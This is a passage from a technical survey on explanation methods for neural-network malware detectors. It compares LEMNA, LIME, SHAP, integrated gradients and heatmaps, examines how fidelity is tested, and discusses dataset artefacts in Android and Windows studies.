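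Guo and colleagues tried LEMNA, with 500 copies, K = 6 and S = 0.0001, on a network that finds where functions begin in sequences of 200 bytes. In the sequence `90 90 90 90 83 ec 4c`, the network correctly picked `83`, and LEMNA gave the highest score to a `90` before it. A reverse engineer would recognise this `90` as a sensible reason for the choice, because the byte is an instruction that does nothing, and compilers often insert a run of them before a function to align it in memory.

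Finding function starts is a different task from detecting malware, and for their malware experiment Guo and colleagues used PDF files described by 135 hand-chosen features. These features have no natural order, so the researchers set S to 10,000, which in effect switches fused lasso off. Their study therefore didn't test fused lasso, the part of LEMNA designed for code, on malicious code.

When Warnecke and colleagues later applied LEMNA to DAMD's opcode sequences, the grouping blurred the result. For one malicious app, LEMNA gave 2,048 opcodes a score above 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a white-box method that passes the score backwards through the network and preserves its total at each layer, gave only 14 opcodes such a score. The blur is to be expected because Warnecke and colleagues set S to 0.001 for these sequences. Taken literally, the constraint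 allows the weights of any two opcodes in an app to differ by at most 0.001, however far apart the opcodes are. LEMNA did better than LIME in Guo and colleagues' own tests, but *SoK* cites later evidence that it may do worse than both LIME and SHAP in security.

### Computing costs

Warnecke and colleagues timed the methods on an ordinary server processor. Here are the average times per app for the network that uses Drebin's checklist and for DAMD, whose longest input had about 530,000 opcodes:

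| Method | Drebin's checklist | DAMD's opcode sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.008 s | 0.011 s |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 s | 0.69 s |
| LIME | 0.031 s | 0.74 s |
| SHAP | 9.1 s | 4.5 s |
| LEMNA | 4.6 s | 690 s |

The times for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA exclude the time spent making the copies and running the detector on them, so the real gap is larger than it looks. LEMNA needed about an hour for the longest app, compared with the 10 seconds that Guo and colleagues report for their much shorter inputs. An hour could be acceptable for a difficult sample, given how long an analyst spends on one, but it is too slow for explaining every app that an app store receives. Integrated gradients seem the sensible default for long inputs when the network's weights are available.

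### A behaviour that needs two features

Suppose a detector flags an app only if it both reads the user's messages and sends data. Let x1 be 1 if the app reads messages and x2 be 1 if it sends data, with each 0 otherwise. The detector's output is then f = x1·x2. For an app that does both, the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0).

For integrated gradients, the path runs through the points (α, α). The gradient for x1 is x2, which equals α on the path:

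```
IG_1 = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2
```

By symmetry, x2 also gets 1/2. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x1 is added first, it contributes 0 and x2 then contributes 1. Adding x2 first reverses these contributions, so each input again averages 1/2.

Deleting either feature drops the detector's score from 1 to 0, so by this measure each feature accounts for the whole score rather than half. Both answers are valid, because how to share the credit between the features is a different question from what would happen without one of them.

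The scores are much less informative than they look, because quite different detectors produce the same ones:

| The detector's rule | f | Integrated gradients and Shapley value, each feature | Score lost by deleting one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features are needed | x1·x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each feature adds half | (x1 + x2)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Either feature is enough | x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 1/2 | 0 |

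An analyst who sees two scores of 1/2 can't tell whether the detector needs both features or whether either one is enough. If it needs both, "reads messages and sends data" fairly describes what it responded to. If either is enough, it would have flagged any app that connects to the internet. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features.

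The two methods can also give different scores when the output depends on a combination of features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x1, x2) with the input (1, 3), which could stand for an app with one call that reads messages and three that send data. Integrated gradients assign the whole score to x1, because it is the smaller number all along the path, whereas Shapley values give each feature 1/2. The researchers concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

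LEMNA's grouping doesn't solve this either. Its fused lasso groups adjacent elements, but an app may well read messages in one function and send data in another, thousands of instructions away. A linear model also still sums the features within a group, so having one of two equally weighted features adds half as much to the score as having both.

The quantity f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) directly measures the interaction between two features. It is 1 if both features are needed, 0 if each adds half and −1 if either is enough. Checking all 190 pairs of 20 API calls is easy, but the 28,245 opcodes in He and colleagues' example form about 399 million pairs. MoonSms's behaviour also involves more than two elements, since it sends a message after a particular event and only at certain hours.

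Even a perfect score for the pair would not show whether the app sends the messages it reads. An app that reads messages to display them and separately sends crash reports also has x1 = x2 = 1. To tell the difference, someone has to follow the data through the code.

### Heatmaps on bytecode images

If the detector takes an image of the bytecode as input, the scores form an image too. Researchers usually display them as a heatmap, with the influential regions in bright colours.

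Grad-CAM is a common way to make one for a convolutional network. Each filter in the last convolution layer produces a small map of its responses across the image. For filter k, call this map A_k. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the detector's score y over all positions in the map to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted maps and drops negative values:

```
a_k       = average over (u,v) of ∂y/∂A_k(u,v)
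heat(u,v) = max(0, Σ a_k × A_k(u,v))
```

Grad-CAM produces a heatmap the size of the last layer's maps, which are usually much smaller than the image, so the program has to enlarge it. The heatmap therefore marks regions and can't identify individual bytes.

Iadarola and colleagues (2021) applied it to a network that sorts greyscale images of DEX files into malware families. In an example that Soi and colleagues reproduce, the heatmap marks a thin horizontal line in the middle of the image as the most relevant bytecode. This shows an analyst where to look, but not what the code there does. Brosolo, Vinod P and Conti (2025) report in *The Road Less Traveled* that the network classified 96% to 97% of 8,446 samples correctly, and that Iadarola and colleagues used the heatmaps to choose among networks with similar accuracy. Developers can use heatmaps this way without knowing what the highlighted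 code does.

Jo, Cho and Moon (2023) instead used a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and applies self-attention to them. The network computes attention weights during every classification, so making a heatmap from them takes almost no extra computation. However, the weights may not reflect what decided the verdict. Sundararajan and colleagues warned, about an older kind of network, that information can reach the output by routes other than attention. This also seems to apply to transformers, since each layer also passes its input forward directly and processes each position separately.

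Brosolo and colleagues compared HiResCAM, occlusion and SHAP maps on about 15,600 Windows malware files from 15 families. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each response by the gradient at the same position, without averaging the gradients first. Occlusion applies the deletion test from the two-feature example to image regions, covering one part of the image at a time and recording how much the prediction changes.

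For six families, the maps mostly highlighted broad areas at the top and bottom of the image. The top contains the file header, which human analysts also check, but a broad area leaves them with a lot of the file to read. For four other families, the maps highlighted narrower areas. Files of the Debris worm, for example, have an unusual empty area just after the header, and the network relied on that part of the image. The maps showed no consistent pattern for the Lamer family, although the network classified it reasonably well.

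The Debris result is probably the most useful of these. An empty area might make a good signature for recognising further copies of the worm, but it doesn't show what the worm does. Replacing individual instructions with equivalent ones hardly changed the heatmaps, which suggests that the network responds to the texture of large regions and not to particular operations. Packing, however, shifted the heatmaps towards the end of the file, where the packer UPX leaves any data appended to the program unchanged.

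### From a highlighted strip to the code

Brosolo and colleagues leave the step from image to code for future work. For a DEX file whose image nobody has resized, the arithmetic is simple. If the image is 256 pixels wide, the pixel in row r and column c, counting from zero, is byte 256r + c. Suppose that the heatmap highlights rows 1,200 to 1,203:

```
first byte = 1,200 × 256 + 0   = 307,200
last byte  = 1,203 × 256 + 255 = 308,223
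length     = 1,024 bytes
```

A DEX parser finds where each method's instructions start and end, so a program can list the methods that overlap these 1,024 bytes and decompile them. If the strip falls in the string data, the program can show the strings and search for the code that uses them. In *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019), Coull and Gardner similarly used a parser and a disassembler to connect a network's responses to parts of Windows files.

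A highlighted square is harder to trace to specific code than a horizontal strip. In the same image, a patch of 16 × 16 pixels covers 16 runs of 16 bytes, each starting 256 bytes after the previous one, and these runs may belong to several unrelated functions. If the image was shrunk first, each pixel can be traced only to a range of bytes.

Jo and colleagues automated this tracing. Soi and colleagues, who discuss both Android systems, object that an analyst must still study the code corresponding to a heatmap to learn what the app does. They add that automatic tracing takes considerable resources and may not give enough detail, because the mapping from pixels to DEX code is uncertain. They prefer a detector that takes API calls as input, because its importance scores refer to named calls.

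A heatmap doesn't explain what code does, but it can help an analyst a great deal by showing which code to read. In an app with 8 MB of DEX files, a strip of 1,024 bytes is about 0.012% of the total. This only helps if the highlighted code is where the malicious behaviour is, and a wrong strip could waste the analyst's time or give false reassurance.

In their work on DAMD, Warnecke and colleagues used importance scores for opcodes to find malicious behaviour. In the GoldDream family, the top-scoring opcodes from LRP and integrated gradients led them to a sequence in a function called `onReceive`, which intercepts incoming text messages and phone calls and stores the details in files that the malware later sends to a server. The sequence was the same in every GoldDream sample.

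Its opcodes fetch an object, treat it as an array, create a second array and start a loop. This looks like the standard way for an Android app to unpack an incoming text message, so an experienced analyst might have guessed the topic from the opcodes alone. But a harmless messaging app could contain the same sequence. To learn that GoldDream passes the messages on, Warnecke and colleagues had to examine the function itself and what the malware does with the files.

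## Fidelity and how it is tested

The GoldDream explanation looks convincing because the highlighted function does intercept text messages, but that doesn't prove the detector relied on those opcodes. An explanation's fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately it represents the detector's behaviour on a particular input.

Fidelity differs from the detector's accuracy, which is the share of files it labels correctly. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) treats the two as independent. A developer investigating a false alarm, for example, needs a faithful explanation of a wrong verdict.

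Fidelity also differs from stability, which means getting the same explanation every time. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, illustrate this with an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture. As an "explanation" of an image classifier, the outline would be perfectly stable but worthless, because it doesn't depend on the classifier. Instability still counts against fidelity, because two conflicting rankings of the same features can't both be correct if the malware detector hasn't changed between runs.

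Plausibility is how convincing a person finds an explanation. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, describe it as alignment with human explanations and treat it separately from faithfulness. They found only one study that included expert judgements of explanations for malware verdicts, all from a single expert.

### The deletion test

Nobody can read a network's reasons directly, so most tests of fidelity change the input and record how the output responds. Warnecke and colleagues call their version descriptive accuracy. For an input x that the detector f assigns to class c, such as "malicious", it is the score for c that remains after someone removes the k features that the explanation ranks highest:

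```
DA_k(x) = f(x without its k highest-ranked features)_c
```

Lower is better, despite the name. If the explanation found the features that mattered, the score should fall quickly as k grows. The area under the curve summarizes the result in one number.

Take six opcodes from the GoldDream sequence: `check-cast`, `array-length`, `new-array`, `const/4`, `if-ge` and `aget-object`. Suppose a made-up detector starts at 0.05 and adds 0.40 for `new-array`, 0.30 for `aget-object` and 0.20 for `if-ge`. The full sequence scores 0.95. A faithful explanation ranks those three opcodes first, in that order. A random ranking removes on average a sixth of the 0.90 at each step:

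| Opcodes removed | Score left, faithful ranking | Score left, average random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The area under the curve, divided by the six steps, is 0.24 for the faithful ranking and 0.50 for the random one. The random ranking is a necessary comparison because removing enough of the app lowers almost any detector's score.

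The test checks only the order of the features. An explanation that gave the three opcodes scores of 100, 2 and 1 would do as well as one that gave the true 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The test can also mislead when either of two features is enough for the verdict, as in the example of reading messages and sending data.

### Inputs that no real program would produce

Removing an instruction from an opcode sequence usually means replacing it with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing. If `new-array` becomes a no-op, a later instruction that stores something in the array has no array to use. Android checks bytecode before running it and would reject this code. The detector's training data probably contained nothing like it, so the score may fall because the input is strange rather than because `new-array` was important. Checklists have the same problem. If someone unticks `READ_SMS` but leaves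 the call that reads messages, the list describes an app that couldn't work.

This is the main objection to deletion tests, and it is already familiar from the blanked-out copies that LIME and SHAP use. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, put it mathematically. They consider Windows files described by groups of features, such as byte frequencies, strings and imported functions. A common form of SHAP fills in missing features with values from other files. If C is the group of features it keeps, the resulting hybrids and the real files follow these distributions:

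```
hybrids:     P(C) × P(rest)
real files:  P(C, rest)
```

The two are equal only if C and the rest are statistically independent. They aren't, because packing a file changes its byte frequencies, strings and imports together. A hybrid might combine the near-random bytes of a packed file with the long readable strings of an unpacked one. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that no real program would produce such hybrids. Their proof shows only that hybrids as a whole are distributed differently from real files, not that any particular hybrid is impossible or that the detector's score for it is misleading.

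One reply is to choose a better replacement value. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), on image models, notes that fidelity metrics need a baseline and that researchers have proposed several. For code, a no-op has the advantage of being a real instruction, though no replacement is neutral.

A more careful option is to fill each gap with a value that fits the rest of the file. Mohseni and colleagues prove that when SHAP does this, it spreads credit to redundant features the detector doesn't use. Suppose four features each reveal whether a file is packed, and the detector uses only one of them. If that feature would score 0.8 on its own, SHAP gives each of the four 0.2. In an experiment on a standard Windows dataset, the team added redundant features without changing the detector, and the scores shrank almost exactly as predicted.

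A feature doesn't even have to be a perfect duplicate to get credit it doesn't deserve. With one used feature B and one unused feature R, the unused one gets

```
score of R = ½ × (average output for files with this value of R − average output for all files)
```

If those averages are 0.7 and 0.3, R gets a score of 0.2, even though the detector ignores it. The averages depend on the dataset, so the same feature could get a negative score in another collection of files. Deletion tests would have a similar problem. If a tester deletes the one feature the detector uses and fills it in from its near-duplicates, the original value is restored, so the detector's score hardly falls and the feature looks unimportant.

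Another approach is to make only changes that leave a working program. For example, `const/4 v0, 1` and `const/16 v0, 1` do the same thing, so swapping them is safe. If the score falls, the detector was evidently sensitive to the opcode. But the swap changes only how the code is written, so the tester can't learn from it whether the detector responds to what the code does. Many opcodes, such as `array-length`, also have no single-instruction equivalent. Removing a whole function and every call to it can leave a valid app, but this changes hundreds of elements at once, so the tester can't tell which one mattered.

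The last reply is retraining. In a procedure called ROAR, researchers delete the top-ranked features from all the files and train a new network on what is left, so that the test files resemble its training data. This largely removes the mismatch, but the result describes the new network, not the old detector. If the old detector relied on the `SEND_SMS` permission, the new one may do equally well with the call `sendTextMessage()`, and the permission will look unimportant. ROAR also requires training a network for every explanation method and every k.

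None of these replies fully answers the objection. Deletion tests are more convincing when they compare explanation methods, because every method is then tested with the same kind of damage to the input. If scores fell only because the damaged inputs were unusual, it shouldn't matter much which method had picked the features to delete.

### Two early evaluations

The choice of explanation method mattered a great deal in Warnecke and colleagues' experiments, which tested six methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detect Android malware. One uses Drebin's checklist and a dataset of 129,013 apps, and the other, DAMD, has a dataset of only 2,123 apps. The remaining two networks detect malicious PDF files and vulnerable source code.

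They also measured sparsity, since an analyst can't check thousands of features. After rescaling all scores to between −1 and 1, they calculated what fraction lies within a distance r of zero, for every r from 0 to 1. The area under the curve of this fraction against r is close to 1 if nearly all features have scores near zero. To measure stability, they ran each method several times and recorded what share of the top-ranked features stayed the same.

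| Method | Score left, Drebin's checklist | Score left, DAMD | Sparsity, DAMD | Stability, Drebin's checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.949 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.833 | 0.480 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.625 | 0.421 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.257 |

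"Score left" is the area under the descriptive accuracy curve, so lower is better. In the other columns, higher is better.

The DAMD column is the best evidence here against the strangeness objection. Replacing the opcodes that LEMNA ranked highest with no-ops left the area at 0.983, so no-ops by themselves barely affected the detector. Replacing those picked by integrated gradients halved the area. Integrated gradients may have happened to pick opcodes whose removal is especially strange, but it seems more natural to conclude that it found opcodes the network used.

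The explanation methods also gave different results. On the source code task, each method produced a different top ten, so an analyst can't choose one just because it is convenient.

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, or LIME for someone without access to the network's weights. Such a person can also train a copy of the detector on its outputs and explain that instead, though strictly the explanations are faithful only to the copy. The top ten features for the copies and the original overlapped by about 70% on Drebin's checklist and about 55% on the PDF task.

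The researchers ran no experiments on robustness, which here means resistance to attackers who manipulate explanations. They rated all six methods weak based on published attacks, mostly on image classifiers. In one kind of attack, a small change to the input produces an arbitrary explanation without changing the verdict. This is harder with malware because the altered program still has to run.

Fan and colleagues carried out a similar study at about the same time. They described Android apps by 295 features (259 API calls, 33 permissions and 3 intents, which are messages that request an action) and used five malware collections of 1,260 to 9,133 samples each, plus 10,000 benign apps. They tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Anchor and LORE, the last two of which produce rules such as "`SEND_SMS` is present and `CHANGE_WIFI_STATE` is absent". Their main detector was a random forest, which combines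 many decision trees, but the methods ranked in much the same order on three other types of detector, including a small neural network.

The agreement score for two explanations is twice the number of features they share, divided by the total length of both feature lists. Two lists of four features with one in common score 2 × 1 / (4 + 4) = 0.25. Average agreement among the five methods was below 0.3 on every dataset. For one app, `READ_SMS` counted as evidence of malware under LIME and as evidence against it under SHAP.

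Their other three criteria sound like Warnecke and colleagues' but measure different things:

- Stability compares explanations of nearly identical detectors, such as forests with 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, and LEMNA averaged below 0.4.
- Robustness is the similarity of explanations within a malware family minus their similarity across families. On a dataset with 36 families, LIME scored 0.61, SHAP 0.35 and LEMNA 0.14.
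- Effectiveness is a deletion test that counts how often the label changes when someone flips the top-ranked features. LIME did best, and with enough features nearly every label changed.

Only the effectiveness measure tests fidelity fairly directly. Two detectors can give the same verdict for different reasons, and a faithful method should then explain them differently, which would lower its stability score. Fan and colleagues partly address this problem by showing that their forests had almost the same ten most informative features. The robustness measure is more doubtful, because a detector may well flag two members of a malware family for different reasons.

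LIME's stability was 0.85 in one study and 0.48 in the other, probably because the number of features differed. LIME has to estimate a weight for each feature, and Fan and colleagues had 295, whereas the network that uses Drebin's checklist had thousands. The different definitions of stability don't explain the gap well, since Fan and colleagues' LIME also used random copies and was subject to changes in the detector as well.

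### Newer results

Both studies are dated, since their malware is from about 2010 to 2018 and their detectors are small by current standards. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) provide a partial update in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*. Their network, XSEC, classifies an input by comparing selected features with learned typical patterns and uses the same comparison as its explanation. They tested it against existing methods on five security datasets, including PDF malware and Windows malware families.

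Sampling methods are still unstable. On the PDF data, two runs of LIME shared only 11.6% of their top ten features. The overlap was 17.0% for SHAP and 38.1% for LEMNA, while integrated gradients again scored 100%. On a comparable PDF task, Warnecke and colleagues had also found the three sampling methods unstable, but in the reverse order, with an overlap of 44.6% for LIME, 41.1% for SHAP and 30.4% for LEMNA.

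Sparsity changed even more. LEMNA's explanations were among the least sparse in Warnecke and colleagues' PDF experiment (0.727) but the sparsest in the new one (0.970), possibly because the researchers implemented and rescaled the scores differently. Shreekumar and colleagues rightly add that a short explanation is useless if it lists the wrong features.

The fidelity results depended on the test. When the researchers kept the top-ranked features and randomised the rest, XSEC did best on three of the five datasets. When they randomised the top-ranked features instead, occlusion did best, as expected, because it works in nearly the same way as that test. XSEC consistently beat LIME, SHAP and plain gradients, but the researchers don't list integrated gradients among the methods it consistently beat. They were evaluating their own system, and the main tests used rows of 38 to 135 features, so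 the results don't show whether the 2019 ranking still holds for opcode sequences.

### When reasonable tests disagree

Removing the important features tests whether they were necessary for the verdict, and keeping only those features tests whether they were sufficient. *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (2025) uses both tests on a detector that takes graphs as input. Its Fidelity+ is the share of files whose label changes when the important part of the graph is removed, and should be high. Its Fidelity− is the share whose label changes when only that part is kept, and should be low.

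Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign these scores to the features:

```
A = (12, 3, 2, 1)
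B = (2, 4, 3, 1)
C = (2, 1, 4, 3)
```

A third test, called infidelity, compares an explanation's numbers with the actual changes in the score. Here it takes the average squared difference from 12, 3, 2 and 1. For B, this is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25.5. The other two tests use only each explanation's two top-ranked features:

| Explanation | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score with only the top two (higher is better) | Score without the top two (lower is better) |
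|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Each test has a different winner. A perfectly predicts the effect of every single deletion, but its top two features contribute almost nothing on their own because the model depends on combinations of features. The disagreement is not a measurement error. The example is artificial, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real detectors, but different methods also did best on the three tests in Shreekumar and colleagues' study.

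Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to claim. Their case study is about letters explaining why a bank refused a loan, but the point also applies to malware detection. A developer who wants to stop a false alarm needs features whose removal would change the verdict. An analyst who wants to know whether a few suspicious calls were enough to trigger the alarm should prefer the test that keeps only those calls. A paper that reports one "fidelity score" without naming the test leaves out information that both need.

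### Faithful but unreadable

In the source code detector, Warnecke and colleagues found high scores for semicolons, brackets and equals signs. The network may well have used these, but they don't help anyone understand a vulnerability. Other highlighted elements, such as the tokens `INT0` and `INT1`, were misleadingly easy to read. They stood for buffer sizes of 50 and 100, which a reader who sees the original code will naturally compare, but the network never received those numbers.

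Raw bytes are a more extreme case. Suppose a detector's score for the flashlight app falls from 97% to 3% when someone replaces a single `2A` byte, and every fidelity test shows that this byte decided the verdict. A parser can determine whether the byte is a jump, an asterisk or the constant 42. If it is the constant 42 in a routine that positions a button, the analyst knows which byte the detector relied on but still doesn't know whether the app is malicious.

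## Malicious behaviour versus accidental differences between files

Suppose a faithful explanation shows that the constant 42, in a routine that positions a button, decided the verdict on the flashlight app. The explanation doesn't show why that constant separates malware from benign apps in the training data. Perhaps most of the malware was built with one app-building kit that puts its buttons 42 pixels from the edge. The detector would then be recognising the kit, so it would also flag a benign app built with it.

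An artefact is a feature that separates malware from benign files in a dataset but is not malicious behaviour. One test is to imagine rebuilding the program from the same source code with different tools or in another year. If the feature disappears but the program still does the same things, the feature is an artefact. For example, an app that sends messages to premium-rate numbers still sends them after its author switches compilers, but the traces of the old compiler disappear.

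If a feature changes when the same app is built differently, it is an artefact of the build, but a feature that stays the same isn't necessarily malicious. An advertising library, for example, is harmless in itself and stays in the app however the programmer builds it. Artefacts can still help with detection, since malware authors may prefer certain tools. But an explanation based on an artefact doesn't describe what the program does, and a detector that relies on one may fail when the authors change their tools.

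### Three networks for Windows programs

To find out what byte-level networks learn, Coull and Gardner, then at the security company FireEye, trained three of them. All have the same design, with an embedding of ten numbers per byte, five convolution layers that alternate with pooling layers, and a final layer that computes the score. Each reads the first 100 KB of a file. They differ only in their training:

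| Network | Training files | Share of malware | Collected | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.27 million | 50% | July to November 2016 | 0.943 | 0.98 |
| Baseline | 15.62 million | 20% | July 2015 to July 2017 | 0.919 | 0.96 |
| Baseline with dropout | the same 15.62 million | 20% | July 2015 to July 2017 | 0.869 | 0.87 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any one of them. F1 combines the share of malware a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. AUC is the chance that a random malware file gets a higher score than a random benign file, so random guessing gives 0.5. The test set was 16.55 million files from the summer of 2018, half of them malware.

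Oddly, the network trained on the least data did best. Coull and Gardner suspect that features specific to malware work best, and that more data and dropout led the other networks to rely on features that occur in both classes. The best network's training data was also split evenly between the two classes, like the test set, which may have helped.

They examined the embeddings first. If a network can treat two bytes as interchangeable, training tends to leave them close together in the embedding, so a byte far from all others probably has a special role. Of the 257 possible symbols (256 byte values and a padding symbol), the small network had 13 such outliers, the baseline 31 and the dropout network 158. The outliers shared by the small and baseline networks were the values `00` to `03`, the letters e, o and t, and `E8`, the opcode of the call instruction.

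Coull and Gardner interpret `00` to `03` as codes for processor registers. That is possible, but `00` is also used as padding throughout Windows files. Similarly, `74` can be the letter t or the opcode of a short conditional jump. An outlier shows that a byte value mattered to the network, but not in which role.

### What the first-layer filters respond to

The context is easier to recover one layer up, in each network's first convolution layer, which has 96 filters. Each filter covers 11 bytes and moves one byte at a time, so it has 102,390 positions in a 102,400-byte input. Coull and Gardner recorded the 100 strongest responses in each of 4,000 files. They then disassembled the code at the strongest responses in six files from the ransomware families NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit.

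Most of the common filters responded either to text, such as the names of imported functions, or to short instruction sequences:

| Network | A filter for text | A filter for instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Small | The characters C, r and @, as in `CryptGenKey` and `CryptEncrypt` | Any `push` instruction |
| Baseline | The letters r and s, as in `GetProcAddress` | Several `push` instructions, then `call` |
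| Baseline with dropout | The word "Directory" | One particular sequence of `mov` instructions |

Some of these features are closely related to behaviour. Ransomware needs encryption functions, and a run of `push` instructions before a `call` is how many Windows programs pass arguments to a function. But as in DEX bytecode, the call instruction doesn't contain the function's name. Coull and Gardner note that the network therefore has no information about where the program uses an imported function, or whether it uses it at all.

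Filters also became more specific with more data and dropout. The most active filter in the dropout network responded only to padding between sections of the file, which is not program behaviour.

### What reaches the verdict

A filter can respond strongly without affecting the score, so Coull and Gardner also computed importance scores for the whole network. They used GradientSHAP, which compares a file with other files chosen at random, here from the 4,000. They added up the ten scores for each byte and merged neighbouring bytes that pushed the verdict in the same direction.

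Slides by Coull and Gardner name the features with the largest scores in the WannaCry worm. Most of them fail the rebuild test:

| Feature | Where it is in the file | Could a rebuild change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum of zero | PE header | Yes, through a linker setting |
| No certificate | PE header | Yes, if the publisher signs the file |
| Rich header | Just before the PE header | Yes, with a linker from another company |
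| Section names `.text` and `.rdata` | Section table | Yes, with another compiler |
| Import and export tables of a second program inside the file | Later in the file | No, because the worm carries another program |
| Names such as `InternetOpenUrlA` and `CreateServiceA` | Import data | Only if the programmer used other functions |

The checksum is a number in the header that is supposed to match the file's contents. Windows checks it for drivers and some system libraries but ignores it in ordinary programs. Many malware files have a wrong checksum, so a checksum of zero is useful evidence of malware, although it doesn't affect what an ordinary program does. The dropout network used the reverse of this feature, treating a nonzero checksum as a sign of a benign file.

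The Rich header puzzled the researchers because it pushed the verdict strongly towards "benign". Microsoft's linker, which joins compiled pieces into one program, adds this block to record its own version and the number of pieces. The contents are encrypted, so they look almost random and a network should learn nothing from them. Coull and Gardner hypothesise that the network detects whether the block is there from the position of some fixed text next to it. If it is present, the programmer used Microsoft's tools, whereas a fair amount of malware is built with other tools, such as Delphi.

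This is a plausible explanation of how a network could infer the compiler from raw bytes without compiler labels, but the paper does not test it. One test would be to add a Rich header to Delphi programs and record whether the score falls.

The import names are the best evidence that the networks learned something about behaviour. WannaCry does contact a web address before it spreads, and it installs itself as a Windows service. However, thousands of legitimate programs import the same functions.

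Instruction sequences were common among the first-layer filters but didn't appear in the end-to-end results. The later layers may have given them little weight, or each of the thousands of short code segments may have scored too low to stand out even if their total mattered. The networks also received only the first 100 KB of each file, and the end-to-end analysis covered just the six ransomware files. The results suggest that no single piece of code determined these verdicts, but code may still have influenced them.

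### Did MalConv learn something different?

MalConv apparently relied on less meaningful features. Demetrio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a version of it and added up the scores for each part of the file. The `.text` section, which holds the code, had a large effect, but two parts of the PE header had a larger one: the COFF header, which describes the file in general terms, and the optional header, which tells Windows how to load the program. Some bytes in the old DOS header also got scores, although Windows uses only two values there.

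In their abstract, they go further and claim that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections, which doesn't fit well with their own finding about `.text`. In a sample of 224 files, Raff and colleagues, who built MalConv, had also found some of its strongest responses in code sections, and they took this as a sign that it uses some executable code.

Coull and Gardner say their results contrast starkly with those of Demetrio and colleagues, and in their slides they suggest the network's depth, its pooling and the dataset as the likely reasons. Depth could well matter, because MalConv has only one convolution layer. It keeps only the strongest response to each filter, without its position, so it can hardly learn that one structure comes right after another. Five layers with pooling between them can combine neighbouring structures step by step, as the Rich header hypothesis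 requires.

However, the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The checksum and the certificate entry are both in the optional header, one of the parts that Demetrio and colleagues found most influential. Coull and Gardner identified each field by name, while Demetrio and colleagues mostly reported totals for whole regions. If both teams had reported totals, both networks might have appeared to rely mainly on headers. MalConv might have appeared to have learned something more sophisticated if both teams had named fields.

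Some of the difference may also come from the attribution methods. Demetrio and colleagues compared each file with an empty one. Bytes that every Windows program shares differ from the empty file, so they can get a score just for being present. This could explain part of the DOS header's score. GradientSHAP compares a file with real files, and a byte that is the same in both gets a score of zero.

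Some evidence suggests that training influences which features a network learns. Coull and Gardner's three networks have the same depth, but the small network's strongest first-layer responses to malware were concentrated at the start of the file, while the dropout network's were spread through it. None of these studies varied depth while keeping the data fixed, so the claim that greater depth produces more meaningful features remains a reasonable guess.

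### Old malware and new benign apps

Researchers can introduce an artefact without noticing when their malware and benign apps date from different years. Public malware collections tend to be old because nobody updates them, whereas anyone can download current benign apps from Google Play. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, found six studies with this mismatch, all of which reported high performance. (This is a different team from the one that re-implemented 12 Android detectors.) One of the six, Fan and colleagues' comparison of explanation methods, used malware from 2010 to 2017 and benign apps from 2019 and 2020.

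To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues collected 165,000 apps from 2010 to 2020 and trained detectors on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps from different periods. These are the results for Drebin, which applies a simple linear classifier to its checklist:

| Malware from | Benign apps from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
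| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

Accuracy was highest when the malware and the benign apps came from different periods. All six models in the study, including the neural network XMal, exceeded 98% accuracy with old malware and new benign apps.

Liu and colleagues then examined the features with the highest importance scores. Many were features that Google had added to Android or retired from it between the two periods. One was a component for showing Google's advertisements, which dates from 2013. When the benign apps were newer, this component was a strong sign of a benign app, with an average importance of 0.92. When the malware was newer, the same component was a sign of malware, with an importance of 0.59.

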